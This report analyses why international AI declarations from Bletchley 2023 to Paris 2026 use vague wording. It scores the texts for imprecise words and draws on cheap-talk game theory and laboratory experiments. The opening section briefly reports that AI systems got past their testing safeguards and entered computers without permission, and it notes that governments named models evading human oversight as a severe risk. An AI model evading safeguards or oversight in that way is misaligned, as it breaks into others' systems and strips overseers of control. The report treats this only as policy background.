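# Why international declarations on artificial intelligence are vague

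## What have governments declared about AI, and in what sense is it vague?

International declarations on artificial intelligence are joint statements in which governments, and more recently companies as well, set out their views on the benefits and dangers of AI and how they intend to respond. The current series began with the AI safety summit that the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. Later summits in Seoul, Paris and New Delhi each produced a declaration. Two more texts appeared outside the summit series in the autumn of 2026, after AI systems had got past their testing safeguards and entered computers without permission. All six texts are public. None is a treaty, and they contain few promises that a government could plainly break.

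### Six texts in three years

Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the European Union agreed to *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023). The British government published it on 1 November, the first day of the summit. It ends with a list of "the countries represented" and has no signatures. New Zealand joined on 23 October 2024. The governments wrote that the most capable AI models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm", whether through deliberate misuse or because people fail to control them. They resolved to study those risks together, to each develop their own policies on them, and to meet again in 2024.

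At the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, leaders of ten countries and the EU adopted the Seoul Declaration and an annex on 21 May, and ministers from 27 countries and the EU adopted a longer Ministerial Statement the next day. Neither list of countries includes China. All three documents are in the Australian Government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024). The leaders made safety, innovation and inclusivity joint goals and backed cooperation between AI safety institutes, the public bodies that test models and research their risks. The ministers were more specific and named two kinds of severe risk, a model that helps non-state actors obtain chemical or biological weapons and a model that evades human oversight. They also planned to identify the thresholds at which such risks become severe, "with the ambition of developing proposals for consideration" before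 the next summit.

By the next summit, in Paris on 10 and 11 February 2025, safety had become a marginal topic. The text that the Canadian Prime Minister's Office released as *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) lists six priorities. The first is wider access to AI, and "safe" is one of seven adjectives in the second. The statement also records that the founding members had already launched a platform and incubator for public-interest AI. The Czech news site Aktuálně.cz reported in *USA a Británie na summitu v Paříži nepodepsaly deklaraci o umělé inteligenci* that 61 countries signed, including China and India, while the United States and Britain declined.

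India hosted the fourth summit in New Delhi in February 2026. Its declaration has the widest support of the six, with 86 countries at release and 91 parties later, and deals mainly with access to AI and its use for economic growth and social good.

On 21 September, the president of Finland, Alexander Stubb, and the prime minister of Norway, Jonas Gahr Støre, launched a one-page appeal, *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (President of the Republic of Finland, 2026). "Frontier" is the usual word for the most capable general-purpose models. At launch, 22 leaders from 20 countries and the European Commission had endorsed the Call (Finland's president and prime minister both signed). A day later, Stanciuc counted 21 countries in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026). The United States, China, Britain and France were not on the list, according to *World leaders call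 for global oversight of frontier AI models* (Hindustan Times, 2026). The leaders called on companies to adopt testing before release and independent evaluation, on governments to coordinate standards and share reports of serious incidents, and on UN member states to "explore creating" an international institution that could set standards and verify compliance. These demands are sharper than anything in the summit texts, but the leaders make no specific commitments of their own.

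The latest text dates from 9 November 2026, when President Emmanuel Macron of France convened about 50 politicians, researchers and company heads by video. The Government of the Netherlands published it as *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), and the Prime Minister of Canada as *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026). It is the only one of the six in which companies make commitments alongside governments. The signers promise a common framework for evaluating frontier models, accept a principle of responsibility for everyone who builds or deploys AI, and commit to sharing information and warnings about incidents.

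Sources disagree about which governments signed it. The Dutch government's page lists nine governments (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, Norway, the Netherlands, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom) and nine companies. But ASCII.jp reported in *高市首相、フロンティアAIの「制御の喪失」リスクに言及* (2026) that Japan took part in the meeting and declined to join the resulting document, and that its chief cabinet secretary, Minoru Kihara, thought it too early to settle on a particular approach. *ROUNDUP/KI-Risiken*, by the German news agency dpa-AFX, draws on the French presidency's announcement and distinguishes the eight countries whose leaders joined the video call from the six governments that signed (Bahrain, Canada, Finland, France, Norway and the Netherlands). Those eight countries and France, the host, are the nine on the Dutch page, so the page probably lists the governments that attended instead of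 those that signed.

*Bazı ülkeler ve teknoloji şirketlerinden yapay zeka adımı* (2026), from the Turkish broadcaster NTV, reports that the Canadian Prime Minister's Office listed the same six, along with ten companies and four civil society organisations. The Dutch page omits one of the companies, Sakana AI. The declaration remains open to new signers. The United States, China, Google and Meta were among those that had not signed at its launch, as BetaKit reported in *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security*, although the American treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, had joined the call.

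### General, vague and ambiguous wording

In everyday speech, people call a text vague if it leaves them unsure what its signers have to do. "Imprecise" is a better broad term, because philosophers of language use "vague" more narrowly and distinguish it from "general" and "ambiguous". The Bletchley Declaration contains examples of all three.

The governments at Bletchley resolved to broaden their cooperation with "further countries". That phrase is general, meaning that it covers a wide range of cases but has a clear boundary. It doesn't specify which countries or how many, but a state either took part at Bletchley or did not, so there was no dispute over whether New Zealand counted when it joined in 2024. "Over six feet tall" is general in the same way, because it applies to millions of very different people, but measuring someone's height settles whether it applies to them.

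The declaration places a particularly strong responsibility for safety on those who develop AI systems that are "unusually powerful and potentially harmful". "Unusually powerful" is vague because it has no clear boundary. The phrase plainly excludes a spam filter and includes the strongest model in the world, but two honest people could know every relevant fact about some models in between and still disagree, just as they could over whether a man of five foot eleven is tall. Legislators can fix this by choosing a threshold, even a slightly arbitrary one. Under the EU's AI Act of 2024, a general-purpose model is presumed to carry systemic risk if its training used more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations.

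Ambiguous wording has two or more distinct readings, so each signer can claim its own. The declaration's definition of frontier AI covers highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in today's most advanced models". "Today" may mean the day of the summit, in which case the bar is fixed at the level of November 2023 and many ordinary products of 2026 exceed it. Or it may move with the calendar, so that the definition covers only the few leading models at any given time. Each reading is fairly precise, but the two disagree about typical cases, such as a model that would have led the field in 2023 and that anyone can now download for free, whereas a vague word leaves borderline cases in doubt. The sentence is also ambiguous about "relevant specific narrow AI", because the punctuation leaves open whether a narrow system must reach the same bar or need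 only be able to cause harm.

The September 2026 Call has an ambiguity that matters more in practice. The leaders ask companies to develop safety protocols "including mandatory pre-deployment testing". Newspapers took this as a demand for compulsory tests, and it may be one, but it is addressed to companies, which cannot pass laws. Signers who dislike regulation can read "mandatory" as a rule that each company imposes on itself, while those who favour regulation can read it as an invitation to legislators.

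### What a hedge does

A hedge is a phrase that lets a signer decide whether or how a commitment applies to it. At Bletchley, governments resolved, with regard to frontier risks, "to identify, understand and as appropriate act". A government that identifies a serious risk and then does nothing can say that action was not appropriate, because the Bletchley Declaration contains no test of what is appropriate and names nobody to apply one. Without "as appropriate", that government would have broken its word. The hedge applies only to acting, so governments were readier to bind themselves, even politically, to studying the risks than to doing something about them.

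A single promise can contain several hedges. In the text on the Government of the Netherlands' page, the developers of frontier models promise to disclose their models' capabilities, limitations and known risks. That promise is unhedged, although it doesn't specify a date or a recipient. Their next promise, to support testing by independent evaluators, applies "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and, at the end of the same sentence, "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices and arrangements". A company that currently admits no outside evaluators could answer that keeping them out is its existing practice. By contrast, the companies' promise to build mechanisms that can shut down their models, "including during training and internal use", is limited only in that the operations must be within their control.

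Some hedges are hard to spot. The same declaration commits its signers to "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards", but these are the standards that the competent national authorities have established or recognised. The phrase sounds stricter than anything else in the six texts, yet what it requires depends on the country. If a country's authorities have not established or recognised any standards, it requires nothing.

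Undemanding wording is a separate problem. In the Bletchley Declaration, governments "encourage" those involved in AI to be open about how they plan to measure and reduce harmful capabilities, and a government keeps that promise simply by encouraging them. They also recognise that "countries should consider the importance of" regulation that favours innovation, which commits them only to the view that countries should think about it. The trouble with such sentences is mostly that they require so little, and more precise definitions would not change that.

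### Not binding and not precise

Florian Martin-Bariteau, who directs the Centre for Law, Technology and Society at the University of Ottawa, told Global News that he had nothing against anything in the November 2026 statement, but that it would never work without regulators to follow it up (*Canada joins AI safety declaration but without 'teeth,' what can it do?*). He was objecting to the statement's lack of force, and the same objection would apply to a declaration full of numbers and deadlines. Other critics object that nobody can tell what the signers have promised. People often make the two complaints together, but they need separate answers.

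An agreement legally binds states when they intend it to create obligations under international law. Even a "declaration" can be a treaty if the parties intend it to be one. This intention usually shows in clauses on ratification, entry into force or settling disputes. The Bletchley, Seoul and November 2026 declarations and the September Call have no such clauses. Like them, the Paris statement of 2025 and the New Delhi declaration have political standing but no legal force.

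Both binding and non-binding agreements can be precise or vague. The United Nations Framework Convention on Climate Change of 1992 is a binding treaty, yet its stated objective is to keep greenhouse gases below a level that would cause "dangerous" human interference with the climate, with no figure for that level. The 35 states that signed the Helsinki Final Act of 1975, including the United States and the Soviet Union, made sure that it was not a treaty. But in it they promised to give each other at least 21 days' notice of any major military manoeuvre involving more than 25,000 troops, which was specific enough for other governments to check.

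The AI declarations contain a few commitments that can be checked. "We look forward to meeting again in 2024" is a very weak commitment, but it is precise, and the governments did meet on 21 May of that year. In November 2026 the signers agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format and to create a public repository for them. They set no date, and each publisher will decide what is sensitive, but anyone will be able to see whether the repository exists.

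This separation matters for explaining the imprecise wording. Governments may have good reasons to avoid a treaty, such as slow ratification or opposition in parliament. Those reasons would explain why the texts lack legal force, but not why they use phrases like "as appropriate", since the same governments could have put dates and figures in a non-binding text, as their predecessors did at Helsinki. Kenneth Abbott and Duncan Snidal, two scholars of international institutions, accordingly score agreements separately for obligation and precision.

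### The rival explanations

Five explanations of the imprecision compete, and more than one can hold for the same sentence.

The first explanation comes from the economic theory of communication. When a government's interests partly conflict with those of its listeners, they will believe only broad statements from it, so even an honest government speaks in broad terms. The second is that a text that needs every participant's assent tends to lose whatever any one of them would refuse. The third is that governments choose soft law, meaning arrangements that are weak in obligation, in precision or in the powers they give to third parties, because such arrangements are quicker to conclude and easier to change. The fourth is what diplomats have long called constructive ambiguity, in which negotiators who cannot agree knowingly choose words that each side can read its own way, and so postpone the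 dispute. The fifth is that AI changes so quickly and unpredictably that a precise commitment might be wrong or obsolete within a year of its signing.

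## How can imprecision be measured, and how do the AI declarations score?

Testing the five explanations requires a way to compare how imprecise texts are, and readers' impressions are unreliable. In 2000 Kenneth Abbott and four co-authors described the European Union as highly precise, but in 2019 Liesbet Hooghe and colleagues called it an organisation of "studied imprecision". The political scientists Gastinger and Schmidtke (2023), who point out this disagreement, instead use a list of words that gives the same result for any document, whoever applies it.

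### A dictionary of imprecise words

Gastinger and Schmidtke built their dictionary of imprecise words from other scholars' work. Two articles from 2000 had established obligation, precision and delegation as the standard scales for international agreements. Gastinger and Schmidtke collected the 473 later articles that cited either one and had at least five citations themselves, then noted which words these scholars had treated as signs of imprecision. Seven words form the core of the dictionary: "appropriate", "reasonable", "critical", "necessary", "essential", "substantial" and "adequate". Synonyms from the *Oxford Thesaurus of English* brought the total to 54.

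To score a text, they split it into sentences at full stops, colons and semicolons, and dropped any sentence of four words or fewer. They marked a sentence as imprecise if it contained at least one word from the dictionary. The score is the percentage of sentences marked, so a treaty of 200 sentences with 20 marked scores 10%.

The measure counts a sentence as vague if it contains one vague word, because that word makes the whole sentence vague. Suppose a treaty obliges each party to "take appropriate measures by 1 March". The date is exact, but "appropriate" is vague, so on 2 March nobody can tell whether a party has kept the promise. A second vague word would change little, so the measure ignores it.

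The list is deliberately short. Most ordinary words are somewhat vague, so a dictionary of all of them would mark nearly every sentence. Gastinger and Schmidtke therefore left out expressions such as "common interest" and "good faith" and kept only words that, in their view, negotiators habitually use to widen the room for interpretation. That choice assumes a motive, but drafters could equally write "appropriate" because they don't know what the right measure would be. A high score therefore shows that a text leaves latitude but not why.

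Another approach also relies on human judges, but consults them systematically. *How Vague Are International Agreements?*, a dissertation from Darmstadt, develops indicators of vagueness from a survey of experts in international law and applies them to the climate convention and the nuclear non-proliferation regime. The dictionary method is cruder, but takes almost no effort to apply to a new text.

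### Scores for 76 founding treaties

Gastinger and Schmidtke applied the dictionary to the founding treaties of 76 international organisations, each with at least 50 permanent staff. They excluded preambles, annexes and protocols, which left almost 20,000 sentences. The average score was 9.3%. "Necessary", "appropriate" and "reasonable" accounted for more than 1,500 imprecise sentences, while the next seven words together accounted for about 500.

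The Bangkok Declaration, the short text with which five governments founded the Association of Southeast Asian Nations (ASEAN) in 1967, had the lowest score, zero. The Helsinki Final Act, the founding text of what is now the Organization for Security and Co-operation in Europe, had the highest, 23.4%. It scored this high even though it required 21 days' notice of large military manoeuvres, because the score is an average over a whole text, which can contain a few exact promises among hundreds of loose ones.

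A regression then estimated how the score varies with each of four features while holding the others constant: the number of founding states, whether exactly one of seven major powers was among the founders, how much authority the members delegated to a secretariat, and how far they pooled authority by giving up vetoes or accepting binding decisions. The share of imprecise sentences was about 15 percentage points higher in treaties with a single major power among the founders. Going from the lowest to the highest level of delegation added about 20 points. Both estimates are very large for a sample whose scores span only 23.4 points, so their direction is more reliable than their size.

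Both findings have plausible explanations, though Gastinger and Schmidtke make no causal claim for either. A powerful state may demand loose rules as a condition of joining, so that it can interpret them to suit itself without openly breaking them. Members who set up a secretariat may want to give it room to deal with cases they can't foresee.

Neither the number of founding states nor pooling had a reliable effect on imprecision in the main model. When the number of states was tested alone, though, treaties with more members were more imprecise, as one would expect if vague words help governments with diverse preferences to agree. The paper suggests that 76 treaties may be too few to detect a small effect, or that a larger membership also gives states a reason to want exact terms, so the two tendencies cancel out.

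The findings on major powers and delegation held up in most of the further tests, including when the authors removed three outliers, one of them the Helsinki Final Act, and when they cut the dictionary to its seven core words. But a finer measure of how unequally power was distributed had no effect, and delegation narrowly missed statistical significance when the authors counted the share of imprecise words instead of sentences. Schmidtke and Gastinger's conference version of the study, *Explaining Textual Ambiguity in International Organization*, covered 71 treaties and also found more ambiguity where the members had common-law traditions, but that effect was not significant in the published article.

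### Counting the AI declarations

Gastinger and Schmidtke studied only founding treaties, so the counts for the AI declarations are this report's own. The counts follow the same rules for dividing a text into sentences, treat each bullet point as the start of a new sentence, and omit titles, headings and lists of signers. They include only the seven core words, in exactly the forms given above. Counting the other 47 words as well could raise a score but not lower it.

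By these rules, ten of the 35 sentences (29%) in *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* contain a core word. The third paragraph lists "appropriate human oversight" among the matters that need attention, and the fourth includes "Substantial risks may arise". The fifth contains "where appropriate" twice and "as appropriate act" once. The sixth has "as appropriate" again, and the seventh has "other appropriate measures" and "context-appropriate transparency". The last two examples, "collaborating as appropriate" and "appropriate evaluation metrics", are in the second point of the agenda.

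This figure changes slightly with the counting rules. If colons don't end a sentence, there are 32 sentences and the score is 31%. If the hyphenated "context-appropriate" doesn't count, the score is 26%. Under any of these rules, Bletchley scores higher than the Helsinki Final Act did with the full dictionary.

Five of the ten are hedges, either "where appropriate" or "as appropriate". Four more use "appropriate" as a vague adjective before a noun such as "measures". The tenth, "substantial risks", describes the state of the world and gives nobody any latitude. Without the word "appropriate", the score would fall from 29% to 3%.

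The other five texts differ widely. The last column of the table shows the score after adding "trustworthy" and "human-centric" to the seven words.

| Declaration | Sentences | With a core word | Score | With two words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley, November 2023 | 35 | 10 | 29% | 34% |
| Seoul (leaders), May 2024 | 15 | 0 | 0% | 20% |
| Paris, February 2025 | 27 | 1 | 4% | 15% |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | 34 | 3 | 9% | 12% |
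| Call for Control, September 2026 | 13 | 0 | 0% | 0% |
| Paris, November 2026 | 32 | 7 | 22% | 22% |

The Seoul figure covers only the leaders' text, as published in the UK government's *Seoul Declaration for safe, innovative and inclusive AI* (2024), and excludes the annex and the ministers' longer statement. The single hit in the 2025 Paris statement, in the version from the Prime Minister of Canada (2025), is in a passage that calls the earlier summits "essential" to international cooperation.

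The New Delhi summit declaration, published by India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026), uses "critical" to describe resources that countries need and "where appropriate" to qualify a remark about open-source applications. Its signers also recognise the importance of "appropriate policy frameworks", among other things. All three expressions were already in the 10 February draft in the Council of the EU's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026), nine days before the participants gathered. The final text makes only small corrections to that draft, so the negotiators must have settled on these expressions before the summit.

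The declaration of November 2026 comes second, and its imprecise words are more varied. The text on the Government of the Netherlands' page uses every core word except "critical". But "the necessary foundations", "the necessary trust" and "a substantial contribution" are close to padding, and calling rapid alert systems "essential" gives nobody any leeway. The three imprecise terms that matter are in commitments: developers will support independent testing "where appropriate", they will give their governance structures "adequate resources", and policy makers will protect whistleblowers who raise concerns on "reasonable grounds". Counting only the sentences where vagueness has consequences would therefore give three out of 32, or 9%. The equivalent figure for Bletchley, which excludes "Substantial risks" and the passing mention of human oversight, is eight out of 35, or 23%.

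Neither of the regression's two main findings explains this pattern. The first is that founding treaties at the bottom of the delegation scale had fewer imprecise sentences. All six AI texts are at the bottom of that scale because none gives a secretariat any authority, yet Bletchley scores higher than any treaty in the sample. The second is that treaties with a single dominant founder were vaguer, but six of the seven major powers were at Bletchley (all but Russia). The September Call had only one of the seven, Germany, and scores zero. By the French and Canadian accounts, the November declaration also had only one, France, and scores 22%.

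The score also doesn't rise with the number of parties. New Delhi has 92 endorsers on the Indian ministry's list and scores 9%, while Bletchley had 29 parties and scores 29%. These six texts don't support the statistical pattern found in 76 treaties, but they are too few and too short to refute it.

### What the scores leave out

The comparison with treaties is loose because Gastinger and Schmidtke excluded preambles, reasoning that they are mostly exhortation and that states bargain less over their wording. By that standard, a declaration on AI is nearly all preamble, since it has no articles that create rights or duties. This does not seem to inflate Bletchley's score, because the part that most resembles a preamble lowers the total. Core words appear in two of the 17 sentences in the first four paragraphs, which describe AI and its risks. They appear in eight of the 18 sentences (44%)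 from the fifth paragraph on, where governments turn to what they and others should do.

The declarations' scores are also sensitive to single words because the texts are short. The treaties average about 260 sentences each, while Bletchley has 35 and the September Call 13, so one word can move Bletchley's score by three percentage points and the Call's by eight. In the version from the President of the Republic of Finland, the Call includes a request that evaluators get "sufficient access" to assess risks. "Sufficient" is one of the dictionary's synonyms, and adding it to the short list would raise the Call's score from zero to 8%. Counting related forms would also add one sentence each to the totals for the Call ("appropriately"), Bletchley ("critically" and "necessity", in the same sentence) and the November declaration ("necessity").

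The dictionary also reflects the vocabulary of treaties, which differs from that of AI declarations. "Trustworthy" and "human-centric" are at least as vague as "appropriate". Gastinger and Schmidtke's approach excludes such adjectives by design, but in AI declarations they largely serve the purpose that "reasonable" serves in a trade agreement. Adding just these two words raises the Seoul Declaration's score from zero to 20%, although one of the three matches is in the title of a United Nations resolution. The November 2026 declaration contains neither word, so its score does not change. Adding "responsible", "inclusive" and "safe" would raise most of the scores again, and there is no obvious point at which to stop adding words.

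The count does not detect ambiguity. The sentence in which the governments at Bletchley defined frontier AI counts as precise because it contains no core word, even though "today's most advanced models" is ambiguous. The same is true of "mandatory" testing in the September Call. Any explanation that relies on ambiguous wording needs other evidence, such as drafts or what the signers later claimed the words meant.

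A text that commits its signers to almost nothing can also score low. ASEAN's founders did not want their organisation to develop quickly, and they wrote a short declaration that gave it few tasks and no strong secretariat. One of its aims is to promote collaboration on "matters of common interest", a phrase the dictionary does not include. The New Delhi declaration is similar. Its signers "take note" of something in six of its 34 sentences, and "voluntary" appears in ten. This wording makes it clear to governments that they owe nothing.

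## How can conflicting interests alone make honest statements coarse?

The first of the five explanations starts from a partial conflict of interests between a government and its listeners. Communication is easy when interests coincide. The members of a bomb disposal squad, an example from Dean's lecture notes *Cheap Talk* (2017), have every reason to tell one another the truth. Communication is useless when the speaker wants the same response whatever the truth is. A lecturer in a course on MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of an employer who asks applicants how good they would be at a job and learns nothing, because they will all say they would be good. Governments that negotiate over AI usually fall between these cases, and Crawford and Sobel (1982) worked out what a speaker can credibly say there in *Strategic Information Transmission*.

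Their model concerns cheap talk, meaning statements that the speaker can make without giving anything up, that bind no one and that the listener cannot directly verify. A non-binding declaration about what a government is willing to do is close to cheap talk, but the Helsinki promise to announce large manoeuvres was not, because other governments could see whether troops had moved without warning.

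### One speaker, one listener and a bias

Suppose a government knows how much restraint on its AI developers it would accept, measured from 0 (none) to 1 (the strictest rules under discussion). Its partners do not know the number and think every value is equally likely. The government makes a statement, and the partners then decide how much restraint to impose on their own developers.

The partners want to match the government's true number, because going further would handicap their own companies and falling short would miss a chance for joint restraint. The government wants them to go somewhat further than it would go itself. Economists call this gap the bias, b. A government with a true number of 0.4 and a bias of 0.05 wants its partners to choose 0.45.

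Each side's loss is the square of the distance between what the partners do and what that side wanted, so a miss of 0.2 counts four times as much as a miss of 0.1. Both sides know all this, including the size of the bias, but only the government knows its number. This is the "uniform-quadratic" case, the simplest version of a theorem that covers many other losses and probabilities. Kono and Kandori's 2021 *Corrigendum* to the 1982 article showed that some statements in the original proof were wrong and supplied a correct proof, so the theorem still holds.

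### Why exact figures fail and broad ranges survive

If the partners believed exact figures, a government at 0.40 that wants 0.45 from them would say 0.45. The partners could work this out and subtract 0.05 from whatever they heard, but then the government would say 0.50. Whatever exact code the two sides use, a government at 0.40 does best by sending the message that a government at 0.45 would send. Any bias, however small, therefore rules out exact disclosure. A government that really is at 0.45 also suffers, because it can't distinguish itself from a less willing one.

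Suppose that the bias is 0.2 and that the government can make only two statements, "below 0.1" and "above 0.1". Partners choose the middle of whichever range they hear, 0.05 or 0.55. A government at 0.08 wants them to choose 0.28, which is 0.23 from the lower response and 0.27 from the higher one, so it tells the truth. A government at 0.4 wants 0.6, which is closer to 0.55, so it also tells the truth. At exactly 0.1, the government wants 0.3, which is 0.25 from either response, so it has no preference.

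Broad statements are credible because a government cannot use them to exaggerate slightly. The government at 0.08 would like to overstate its willingness a little, but the only higher statement available would raise its partners' response by 0.5, more than it wants.

An honest statement of this kind can still mislead. If a government at 0.12 truthfully says "above 0.1", its partners respond with 0.55, but they would have come much closer to 0.12 if it had said "below 0.1". In a survey also titled *Strategic Information Transmission*, Blume, Lai and Lim (2017) report that Blume and Board call a sender "intentionally vague" in such cases, because the receiver would have preferred a different message.

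### How many ranges fit

The same reasoning gives the length of every range. Take two neighbouring ranges that meet at a cutoff c, the lower of length L and the upper of length M. The partners respond with the midpoints, c − L/2 and c + M/2. A government exactly at the cutoff wants c + b, and it must be indifferent between the two statements. If it strictly preferred one of them, so would governments just on the other side of the cutoff, and they would misreport. Its distance from the lower response is L/2 + b and from the upper response M/2 − b. Setting these equal gives

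M = L + 4b.

Each range is therefore longer than the one below it by four times the bias. With N ranges, of which the shortest has length L, the lengths add up to NL + 2N(N − 1)b, and this total must equal 1 because the ranges cover the whole scale. Since L has to be greater than zero, N ranges are possible only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

For b = 0.05, the left-hand side is 0.6 with three ranges and 1.2 with four, so three is the maximum. The shortest range has length (1 − 0.6)/3 ≈ 0.133, and the others have lengths 0.333 and 0.533. For b = 0.2, the left-hand side is 0.8 with two ranges and 2.4 with three, so two is the maximum. For b = 0.25, it is exactly 1 with two ranges, which is too much, so a government with that bias or a larger one can convey nothing.

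The table gives the listener's remaining uncertainty as a variance, the average squared error of the listener's best guess. The variance within a range of length L is L²/12, and each figure in the table is the average across ranges, weighted by their probabilities. Before any statement, the variance is 1/12, or about 0.083.

| Bias | Most ranges possible | Cutoffs | Remaining variance | Uncertainty removed |
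|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.023, 0.086, 0.189, 0.331, 0.514, 0.737 | 0.003 | 96% |
| 0.05 | 3 | 0.133, 0.467 | 0.016 | 81% |
| 0.2 | 2 | 0.1 | 0.061 | 27% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | none | 0.083 | 0% |

The ranges get wider as willingness increases. With a bias of 0.05, a reluctant government can place itself between 0 and 0.133, but the most willing one can say only that it is somewhere above 0.467. *Strategic Communication with a Small Conflict of Interest* (Dilmé, 2022) explains that a speaker tempted to overstate will be honest only if higher values are communicated more coarsely. Ambitious promises therefore have to be looser than refusals, which can be fairly exact. The pattern would reverse if the government wanted its partners to do less than it does itself.

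Coarseness hurts the speaker as well as the listener. With a bias of 0.05, the government's average loss is 0.0184 when it uses three ranges. If it could commit in advance to always stating its exact number, its loss would be 0.0025, the square of the bias. It speaks loosely because nobody would believe a more exact statement. Both sides would therefore gain from a way to check what the government says.

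### A ceiling on precision

The calculation gives the largest number of ranges that the bias permits, but the two sides may use fewer. An equilibrium is a pattern of behaviour in which neither side can do better by changing only its own part. There is always an equilibrium, which economists call babbling, in which the government chooses its words without regard to its number and the partners ignore them. The government has no reason to choose its words with care if the partners ignore them, and the partners have no reason to listen if the words don't depend on the number.

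A game with a bias of 0.05 has equilibria with one, two and three ranges. Blume and colleagues note that, in general, there is an equilibrium for every number of ranges from one up to the maximum. The model therefore limits how precise statements can be but does not predict how close to that limit people will come. If a declaration conveys almost nothing, its signers may have sharply conflicting interests, or they may share most of their interests but were less precise than they could have been.

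Crawford and Sobel favoured the equilibrium with the most ranges, because both sides prefer it before the speaker learns its number. They also argued that it is an obvious outcome for the two sides to settle on. Chen, Kartik and Sobel later looked for a stronger reason, and proposed rejecting any equilibrium in which the speaker with the lowest number would rather the listener knew that number exactly.

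With a bias of 0.05, only the equilibrium with three ranges passes this test. A government at 0 wants its partners to choose 0.05. If they knew its number, they would choose 0, which misses by 0.05. Under babbling they choose 0.5, and with two ranges, which meet at 0.4, they choose 0.2. Both miss by more than 0.05, so the government would rather reveal its number. With three ranges they choose 0.067, which is closer to what it wants than 0 is, so it has no reason to reveal its number. The test is plausible, but it adds an assumption about how people reason. Another well-known test, Farrell's, rejects every equilibrium of the Crawford and Sobel model whenever any informative one exists.

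The model doesn't specify which words the two sides use. Dean notes that the messages could be the names of football teams. Ordinary words help people coordinate, but what they convey depends on the speaker's bias, b, because the cutoff between the two ranges is 0.5 − 2b. If a government with a bias of 0.2 calls its willingness "high", its partners should conclude that its willingness is above 0.1. If the government's bias is 0.1, they should conclude from the same word that its willingness is above 0.3.

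### What people reveal in the laboratory

Researchers can rarely test the theory on real negotiations because they cannot observe the private number or the bias, but they can set both in a laboratory. In *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games*, Cai and Wang (2003) paired students at the University of California, Los Angeles, so that no two met more than once. In each round, a computer drew 1, 3, 5, 7 or 9 and showed it only to the sender. The sender could name one of these numbers or have the computer pick one at random from a set, and the receiver then chose an action from 1 to 9.

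Receivers earned up to 110 points, and less the further their action was from the true number. Senders earned most if the action exceeded the true number by a bias of 0.5, 1.2, 2 or 4. At a bias of 0.5, the sender can in theory be fully honest, because the numbers are two apart and even the smallest exaggeration would raise the action further than the sender wants. At 1.2, messages should be able to separate only {1, 3} from {5, 7, 9}, and at 2 only 1 from the higher numbers. At 4, messages should convey nothing about the number.

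The table compares the predicted correlations with those that Cai and Wang found across 92 students and 1,110 plays of the game. A correlation of 1 means two things move together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated.

| Bias | True number and message: predicted | Found | True number and action: predicted | Found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.000 | 0.916 | 1.000 | 0.876 |
| 1.2 | 0.750 | 0.896 | 0.866 | 0.830 |
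| 2 | 0.500 | 0.734 | 0.707 | 0.618 |
| 4 | 0.000 | 0.391 | 0.000 | 0.207 |

As predicted, the further interests diverged, the less the messages conveyed and the less the receivers' actions tracked the truth. But senders revealed more than the theory allows at every bias above 0.5. When the bias was 4 and the message was "5", the true number averaged 3.25, so the message carried information. Students who played 31 rounds did not clearly move towards the predicted behaviour.

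Receivers did not always benefit from this extra candour. At biases of 1.2 and 2, their actions followed the truth slightly less closely than the theory predicts, although the messages were more informative. Cai and Wang attribute this to people reasoning to different depths. Some senders told the truth and others added the bias, while some receivers believed the message and others subtracted the bias. When a truthful sender met a receiver who subtracted, the receiver guessed too low. Such mismatches roughly cancelled out the gains from candour, which may be why average earnings at a bias of 4 were 51.4 points, close to the predicted 50.5.

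These results are typical. Blume and colleagues review many experiments, going back to Dickhaut, McCabe and Mukherji in 1995, and find that senders convey less information as interests diverge but are still more honest than theory predicts. In one experiment, Wang, Spezio and Camerer filmed senders' eyes and found that their pupils widened more when they told bigger lies, which suggests that deceiving people takes effort or causes guilt.

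Most of these experiments limited senders to numbers, which may have artificially encouraged exaggeration. *Numeric vs natural language messages in experimental cheap talk games* allowed free text and still found both exaggeration and more honesty than the theory predicts. Free text also made outcomes more efficient, and senders gained more from it than receivers did.

Students playing for small sums are a poor substitute for foreign ministries, whose staff are expected to doubt what other governments say. The experiments support the claim that conflicting interests make statements coarser more firmly than they support any particular number of ranges. If diplomats are as candid as students, their statements could be more precise than the formula suggests, and conflicting interests would explain less of the vagueness in a given text.

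### Choosing between a vague statement and a false one

In Crawford and Sobel's model, lying carries no penalty in itself. But many people dislike lying, and vague words let them hide a fact without lying. For *Hiding an Inconvenient Truth* (2010), Serra-Garcia, van Damme and Potters designed an experiment at Tilburg University to test whether people use vague words this way.

Two players could each contribute to a joint project whose value was low, middling or high. At the low value neither should contribute, and at the high value both should. At the middling value both would be better off if both contributed, but each would do better still by letting the other contribute alone. One player, the leader, knew the value and decided first. The other, the follower, didn't know the value but saw the leader's decision before making their own.

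Without messages, this works well because followers who see a leader contribute can't tell whether the value is middling or high, and their best response on average is to contribute. A leader who truthfully says that the value is middling would undermine this by giving selfish followers a reason to hold back.

The experiment had three versions, each with 32 participants who played 21 rounds. In one, leaders could not send messages. In the precise version, leaders had to name one value, and when the true value was middling they named a false one 72% of the time, usually claiming it was high. In the third version, they could also name several values or send a blank message. When the true value was middling, false precise claims fell to 32%, and vague or blank messages made up 40%. Leaders stated the exact truth 28% of the time in both versions, so vague messages replaced lies.

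When the value was high, 78% of leaders stated it exactly and only 19% sent a vague or blank message. A rational follower would therefore have treated a vague message from a leader who contributed as a strong sign that the value was only middling. The actual followers did not, and contributed at the middling value 65% of the time, compared with 60% in the version without messages, a difference too small to be statistically reliable.

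Governments could fall into the same pattern. If governments willing to accept firm rules tend to say so plainly, then writing "as appropriate" is evidence that a government is less willing, and its partners may overlook that evidence. Deversi, Ispano and Schwardmann (2021), in *Spin Doctors*, also found that senders profited from vague disclosure at the expense of strategically naive receivers. Receivers found messages easier to interpret when the experimenters required precise disclosure.

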